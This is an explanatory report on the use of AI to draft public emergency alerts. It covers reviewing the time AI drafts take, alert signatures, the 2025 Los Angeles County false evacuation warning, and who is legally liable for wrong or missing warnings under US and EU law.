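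Reading AI drafts carefully uses up much of the time they save. The best evidence comes from doctors who answer patients' messages with AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations, in which researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a trial in which doctors with AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, though many felt less burdened.

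AI may save more time for an official who needs one alert at five lengths than for a doctor who writes one reply, because all five versions contain the same facts. If the official needs 200 versions that each contain different facts, the time saved is closer to the doctor's.

### Proving who sent the alert

Checking the text cannot stop false alerts from somebody who bypasses the office that issues warnings. In recent attacks on US radio stations, hackers broadcast emergency tones and an offensive song through poorly protected equipment. Some stations had never changed the factory password.

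*FCC Adopts New Cybersecurity Requirements for Alerting Systems* (Winslow, 2026) reports that the FCC voted 3–0 on 25 June 2026 to require broadcasters, cable companies and others that carry the Emergency Alert System to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and put their equipment behind a firewall. The FCC has also proposed requiring them to reject unsigned alerts and asked for comments, but it has not yet adopted that rule.

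A digital signature shows whether an alert has been changed since it was signed. The sender's software calculates a short code, known as a hash, from the exact text of the alert and encrypts it with a secret key. The receiver decrypts the code with a matching public key and compares it with a code calculated from the text that arrived. If even one character has changed, the codes differ. FEMA's gateway already signs every alert it passes on. Since 2018, broadcasters have had to reject internet alerts with an invalid signature, but they may still transmit unsigned ones.

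A valid signature proves who sent the alert and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the alert is true. Hawaii's false missile alert came from the proper agency, so a signature check would have let it through. A warning that included a road invented by a model would also get a valid signature once an official approved it.

Signatures also don't cover changes that a model makes to an alert after it arrives. A phone could check the signature on the official text and then show its owner a version that no official has signed. The phone should therefore let its owner open the original with one tap, and should not change the location, the deadline or the recommended action. The June order leaves another gap, because the FCC declined to make phone companies do more against fake phone masts, which might send false alerts directly to phones.

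### Rehearsing with faults

A rehearsal can uncover unexpected faults. In the national test in October 2023, only 23 of 20,682 participating broadcasters and other companies reported a problem with the signature, which suggests that stricter rules would block few real alerts. The test also showed that about 23% of the equipment was running outdated or unsupported software.

An office with an AI tool can test it by replaying a past flood and introducing faults, such as removing half the road list, delaying the weather feed by an hour or cancelling the alert while messages are still going out. Staff can then see whether the tool stops or sends confident but wrong messages. They should use the alert format's exercise setting and tell neighbouring agencies about the test, because apps in Texas and Colorado have reported drills as real emergencies.

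Rehearsals can test reviewers too. If the office hides 20 known errors among the drafts and a reviewer finds 15, she is catching about three-quarters of them. If she then found no errors in a sample of 3,000 messages, that would support an error rate below about 0.13%, not the 0.1% it would support if she caught every error. Occasional planted errors might also keep her alert on ordinary days, though the office must remove them before sending any messages.

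### Tracing and correcting a wrong message

If Hill Road floods after the office has sent messages recommending it as a route, the office has to find everyone who received them. Its records should show who received each message, which facts it contained, when somebody last confirmed those facts and who approved the text. A search for "Hill Road" might then find 14,000 of the 100,000 versions, and the office could send a correction to 140,000 people instead of a million.

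With a library, the office needs to store only the version number and the contents of its slots. With live generation, it has to keep every text, because the same request may produce different words next time. The records will contain addresses and perhaps health details, so the office should restrict access to them and delete them on a fixed date. If a phone adapts the alert for its owner, the office will have no record of the final wording and can correct only the official text.

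The office also needs a way to stop messages that have not gone out yet, and one person on duty who may use it without asking permission. Sending in stages, as Climate RADAR does, makes it easier to stop the remaining messages.

To avoid a delay like Hawaii's, the library should include a correction that names the wrong instruction and replaces it:

> CORRECTION from Millbrook Emergency Office, 5:52 PM: Our 5:40 PM message told you to leave by Hill Road. HILL ROAD IS NOW FLOODED. Leave by Station Road. If you are on Hill Road, turn back. If you passed on our first message, please pass on this one.

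The final sentence is for people who received a copy from a friend and do not appear in the office's records.

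## Who answers for a wrong or missing warning?

Suppose a driver followed the Millbrook office's 5:40 PM message onto Hill Road and drowned before the correction went out. Her family could blame the official who approved the text, the company that sold the drafting software, or the developer whose model wrote it. Each could truthfully reply that someone else controlled part of the alert.

| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
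|---|---|---|
| Official on duty | The facts entered, the decision to warn, the approval | How the model picks its words |
| Agency | Staffing, training, procedures, the road list, the choice of software | The software's code |
| Alert-software company | The approval screen, the model's instructions, the link to FEMA's gateway | Whether Hill Road is open |
| Model developer | The model's training, and when a new version replaces it | What facts the model receives |
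| FEMA | Who may use the gateway, and the format of alerts | Whether an alert is true |
| Phone carrier | Where and how often the alert goes out | The wording |
| Operator of a private assistant | How its chatbot retells the alert | The official text |

To decide who was responsible, a court would need to know which part had failed. That can be hard to find out even without AI, as it was with an evacuation warning in Los Angeles County in January 2025.

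### An evacuation warning for ten million people

On 9 January, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out, county staff prepared a phone alert for people near the new Kenneth Fire, at the western end of the San Fernando Valley. At 3:56 pm it went to almost the whole county, which has about 10 million residents. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reproduces the text, which announced an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming the area. People in Long Beach, miles from any fire zone, could not tell that it was not for them.

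The county sent its alerts with software from Genasys. One program divides the county into evacuation zones, and another sends messages to the chosen zones through IPAWS, the federal gateway. Staff used to draw each area by hand and move files between systems, a method that Los Angeles County (2025) described to Congress as subjective, slow and prone to errors.

The operator chose the right zones that afternoon, but the polygon marking the target area never reached the gateway's phone channel, so the alert went to the entire county. In *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), Garcia's office reported that the software gave staff no warning that the polygon was missing. Staff cancelled the alert in two minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. Hawaii's agency had taken 38 minutes to correct its missile alert.

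Even so, phones kept sounding alerts for days. In *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* (Kofsky, 2025), ABC News published messages in which county staff tried to work out who was sending them. "We didn't send anything out. Promise," a coordinator texted a colleague. The office had no active alerts in its system and wrote to a general FCC mailbox asking for any help.

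### Who investigated, and whom they blamed

Garcia and thirteen other members of Congress sent questions to the county, Genasys, FEMA and the FCC. The county replied that Genasys had traced the fault to one version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. In May 2025 Garcia's office concluded that the software had failed, and said Genasys believed a network disruption had stopped the polygon from uploading.

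Genasys accepted the part about the network but rejected the conclusion, saying "This wasn't a software failure" and blaming poor connectivity and a lack of backup in the middle of a disaster. The two accounts are compatible, because a network can lose a polygon and the program still has a design fault if it then sends the alert to a whole county without requiring the operator to confirm. Genasys added a confirmation step afterwards, along with other safeguards that it says went live within 48 hours, so the check could evidently have existed before the fire.

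Nobody has independently confirmed the network explanation. According to an Associated Press story in Insurance Journal (2025), Garcia's report describes the disruption as something Genasys believed might have happened. The report suggested that the McChrystal Group, the consultants reviewing the county's fire alerts, might investigate the claim further. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that the consultants' 130-page report never mentions the false alert. One county official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, while the county's press centre said Garcia's report had already addressed the false alert.

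The explanation for the repeated alerts also changed. The county first understood that phone masts had stored old messages and sent them when the power came back. Garcia's office rejected that and attributed the repeats to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique number for each message. In its June proposal for new alert rules, the FCC (2026) added that one carrier numbers the same alert differently on each generation of its network, so a phone that moves from 5G to 4G can treat an old alert as new. The commission calls this a potential source of some of the duplicates.

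The county had the state send its phone alerts from 10 to 30 January 2025, then went back to Genasys. Its message templates now carry a date and time. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026) describes monthly drills in which duty officers practise writing alerts and handling system faults. It also describes new work aids that require staff to record who approved each alert. These changes respond to the McChrystal review rather than to the false alert, but the approval records would also help someone investigating a false alert.

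### If a model had written the alert

The investigators in Los Angeles had one text, one sending time and one intended area, but still could not establish the cause. If each resident had received a different text, the investigators would first have needed to find out what each one said.

A model could also have made the mistake more convincing. Readers in Long Beach had some reason to doubt a vague message about "your area" when they could see no smoke. If their phones had personalised the alert by replacing "your area" with each owner's neighbourhood, the missing polygon would have produced an evacuation warning for Long Beach by name. No official would have written those words, and the county would have had no copy of them.

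Establishing who wrote a warning would also be harder. If the official enters "leave by 5 PM" and the model writes "leave this evening", the cause may be the developer's training of the model or the software company's standing instructions, which the official may never have seen. The official's approval is also a cause. An agency can avoid some of this dispute by requiring the software company, in its contract, to store the instructions and hand them over after an accident.

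Even with the instructions, nobody may be able to repeat the request, because developers replace models, sometimes within months. Garcia's office published its findings four months after the false alert. The agency therefore needs an agreement that the exact version will stay available for some years. Even then, the same request can produce a correct text once and a wrong one later.

An investigator who had the old version of the system and the stored request could run that request 1,000 times. If 400 of the texts named the flooded road, the instructions or the data were bad and an ordinary test would have exposed the problem, which points to whoever should have run that test. If only one text named it, a test of 50 would almost certainly have missed the error, and the investigator would look instead at the checks made before the text went to the public.

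### What US rules require of the people who write alerts

No US regulator checks the quality of alerts. The FCC makes rules for phone companies and broadcasters, and it treats IPAWS as outside its proceedings because FEMA runs it. An authority that wants to use IPAWS signs an agreement with FEMA, gets its state's approval for the kinds of alert it may send, buys compatible software and takes an online course. It must also show each month, in a test system, that it can send an alert. None of these steps requires it to write complete messages, and a county could let a model write its alerts without asking the FCC.

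Garcia's office noted in 2025 that FEMA still had not fully set up its programmes for certifying users and software companies, five years after Congress had ordered improvements. In 2020 GAO criticised the FCC for having no goals or performance measures for its efforts to improve phone alerts, and Garcia's office was still asking for such standards five years later.

The FCC's further notice of June 2026 mainly concerns how alerts are delivered. The commission proposes requiring digital signatures on broadcast alerts and giving each phone alert one shared number, so that phones can recognise duplicates. It also asks whether carriers should repeat every active alert at least once a minute. Public comment closed in September.

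The FCC's notice has no section on AI or on how authorities should word their messages. Its question about hazard symbols comes closest to addressing content. New York City's alert service and Cornell Tech found that such symbols doubled comprehension, but in another study they made no difference to how well 16 Deaf people who mainly used American Sign Language understood the alerts. The notice also asks whether phones should read earthquake alerts aloud.

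### Suing a government over a warning

Under American law, a bereaved family has little chance of winning a suit against the government for sending a wrong warning or failing to send one. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions in which officials exercise discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for this exception. Judges ask whether the official had a choice rather than a specific rule to follow, and whether that choice was the kind that involves weighing public policy.

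Warnings often meet both conditions. After fishermen died in a storm off Massachusetts in 1980, their families sued because the government had not repaired a weather buoy. They won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986), treating the upkeep of the buoys as a matter of discretion. A separate 1928 statute frees the federal government from liability for flood damage. In 1954 a federal appeals court applied that statute to a claim that officials had given businesses in Kansas City wrong information about a coming flood.

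States have their own rules. California's Emergency Services Act protects state and local bodies from claims over discretionary functions they perform, or fail to perform, in an emergency. The federal law that created phone alerts also protects participating phone companies, if they meet their obligations, from claims over sending an alert or failing to send one.

The *Berkovitz* test may lead lawyers to advise federal agencies that use AI to keep their safety policies vague. If an agency's manual recommends that staff review AI drafts "where practicable", a person who skips the review has probably exercised discretion. If the manual orders an official to read every version, skipping one breaks a specific rule, and the agency loses the protection that discretion gives it.

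Personalised texts could weaken another common defence. In many states a public body owes its duty to the public in general and not to any one person, unless it has formed a special relationship with that person. In *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987), New York's highest court listed four conditions for one:

- the authority took on a duty to act for the person, by a promise or by its conduct
- it knew that failing to act could lead to harm
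- the two had some direct contact
- the person justifiably relied on the authority

A cell broadcast to a whole district meets these conditions poorly. The invented text to Ana Ortega comes much closer because it addresses her by name and tells her which road to take with her mother's oxygen.

The same court had already held a county liable for a mistake that resembles a matching error. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman phoned 911 about a burglar and was told that help was on its way. The call-taker had written down the wrong address, the police went there, and the burglar killed her. No court appears to have ruled on a personalised warning, and the law varies between states, but an agency that texts individual households may not have the same protection as one that broadcasts.

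The companies lack most of these legal protections, though their contracts may limit what an agency can recover from them. American courts have not settled whether software that writes text counts as a product. If it does, its maker can be liable for a defect even without having been careless.

### European law on AI and warnings

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, that dispatch police, fire crews or ambulances or set their priority, and that triage emergency patients, but it does not mention public warnings. A tool that only drafts flood alerts therefore appears not to be covered by these requirements, even though a wrong alert can do as much harm as an emergency call given the wrong priority.

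A system that writes personalised warnings would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it also set priorities for emergency services. For example, an office might use one system to write to wheelchair users and to rank which of them a fire crew should visit first. The office would then need, among other things, to assign competent people to oversee the system and to keep its logs. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

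Article 50 imposes a separate duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This plainly covers flood warnings. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

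An office that approves drafts one by one meets both conditions and needs no label. The same is most likely true of an office that selects texts from a library that staff have already read. If software sends new texts that nobody has read, the exception doesn't apply. It is less clear whether it applies when an official reads a random sample of 3,000 texts out of 100,000, since nobody has read the other 97,000. It is also debatable whether a text to a single household counts as published.

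Since AI labels can slightly lower belief in a true message, the exception for reviewed text gives offices a good reason to have someone read each warning, but also a reason to count a quick glance as a review. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, while each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

The AI Act does not provide compensation, so an injured person would claim under national law. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive on product liability requires member states to treat software as a product. A claimant will have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was negligent.

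### Does a signature settle who is responsible?

The approval records in Los Angeles and the exception in Article 50 both rest on the idea that somebody should take responsibility for a message. Supporters of mandatory sign-off argue that people cannot hold a model to account, whereas an official can refuse a draft and explain the decision afterwards. An approval record can also clear the official, as in Los Angeles, where the county could show that its operator had selected the right area and attention moved to the software.

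Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* describes the opposite danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a crash and so protect the technology, although the operator had little control over it. An official who approves 200 drafts at 3 am, on a screen that somebody else designed, could easily be blamed in this way.

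Blaming one person can also end an inquiry too early. In 2020 the Canadian province of Ontario sent a false alert about a nuclear power plant, and an investigation attributed it to a duty officer's error. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro point out that the agency took 108 minutes to send a correction. The officer's error may explain the alert, but an agency with a correction ready should not have needed that long to send it.

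In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight asked of them, and that the requirement makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. Green proposes that agencies prove that a tool is suitable, and that its human oversight works, before they use it.

The research on automation bias supports Green's doubt, but it doesn't show that sign-off is worthless. How much responsibility an official takes on by signing off should depend on what they could see. In Los Angeles, the operator had set everything correctly and the software sent the alert without its polygon, so more care at the approval screen would not have stopped it. Someone who approves a draft that shows the wrong road in red beside the official record bears much more of the blame.

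Each party could then be responsible for what it controls. The official would answer for the facts they entered and for errors they could have noticed in the time available. The agency would answer for how much time and help the official had, and the software company for whatever its screen left out. A model developer that switched to a new version without notice would answer for the change. Rehearsals with planted errors could provide the proof that Green asks for. If reviewers missed a quarter of those errors, the agency could not fairly put all the blame on a reviewer after an accident.

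### When no warning comes

A false alert sounds on millions of phones, but people who needed a warning and never got one may not know that anyone should have sent it. *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) summarises a count by California's state auditors of the evacuation zones that got their alerts late or not at all. The auditors did not publish the count until 1 December 2026, almost 23 months after the fires.

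| | Palisades Fire | Eaton Fire |
|---|---|---|
| No phone alert for the evacuation order | 3 zones | 1 zone |
| Alert only once the fire was within half a mile or already there | 5 zones | 9 groups of zones |
| Deaths in the affected areas | 7 | 19, all in the 9 groups |

Of the 31 people who died in the two fires, 26 were in these areas. The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts contributed to any of the deaths. Where a fire moves fastest, alerts are likely to come late, and more people are likely to die whatever the alerts say. Most of the dead were over 50 or had potential disabilities, and the auditors recommended more targeted ways to inform and help people with such needs. Personalised warnings might be one way to do this.

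Officials have reasons to hold back warnings. Steven Kuhr, a former emergency director for New York State, says in a ProPublica article that colleagues have lost their jobs after warning of disasters that fizzled. In Kerr County, Texas, officials sent no alerts through IPAWS before the Guadalupe River flood of July 2025. According to the FCC, authorities kept evacuation orders off the Emergency Alert System during the Los Angeles fires because its radio and television alerts cover whole counties, and an order might have sent some people towards the fire.

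Legal liability for failing to use a better tool would push the other way. The classic American case concerns weather warnings. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges off New Jersey sailed into a gale because neither had a working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable. Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

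Hand later put the test for negligence as an inequality, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose that a checked library of warnings in six languages costs an office $50,000 a year, and that without it one person would die needlessly every 200 years on average. If L is $13 million, roughly the value that US regulators put on preventing a death, then P × L is $65,000 a year, and going without the library is negligent. If the library would prevent only half of those deaths, the benefit falls to $32,500 and the office has done nothing wrong.

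The verdict depends on how many deaths the tool would prevent, which nobody yet knows. Such estimates are hard to verify even for existing software. Genasys states that its system cut the time between a request for an evacuation and the alert from 40–60 minutes to an average of six, and likely saved hundreds of lives, but it does not explain how it estimated the lives saved. Its comparison also leaves out any delay before responders request an evacuation. In the Eaton Fire, officials struggled to tell which areas were at risk, and the auditors named severe winds and a lack of aerial information among the reasons.

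Fear of lawsuits could also do harm if it led a one-person office to buy an untested drafting tool. Immunity would usually block a claim against a county over that purchase, because choosing what to buy is a typical discretionary decision. Private bodies that have to warn people, such as a chemical plant, a dam operator or a riverside summer camp, generally lack that protection, so courts are more likely to hear such a claim against one of them.
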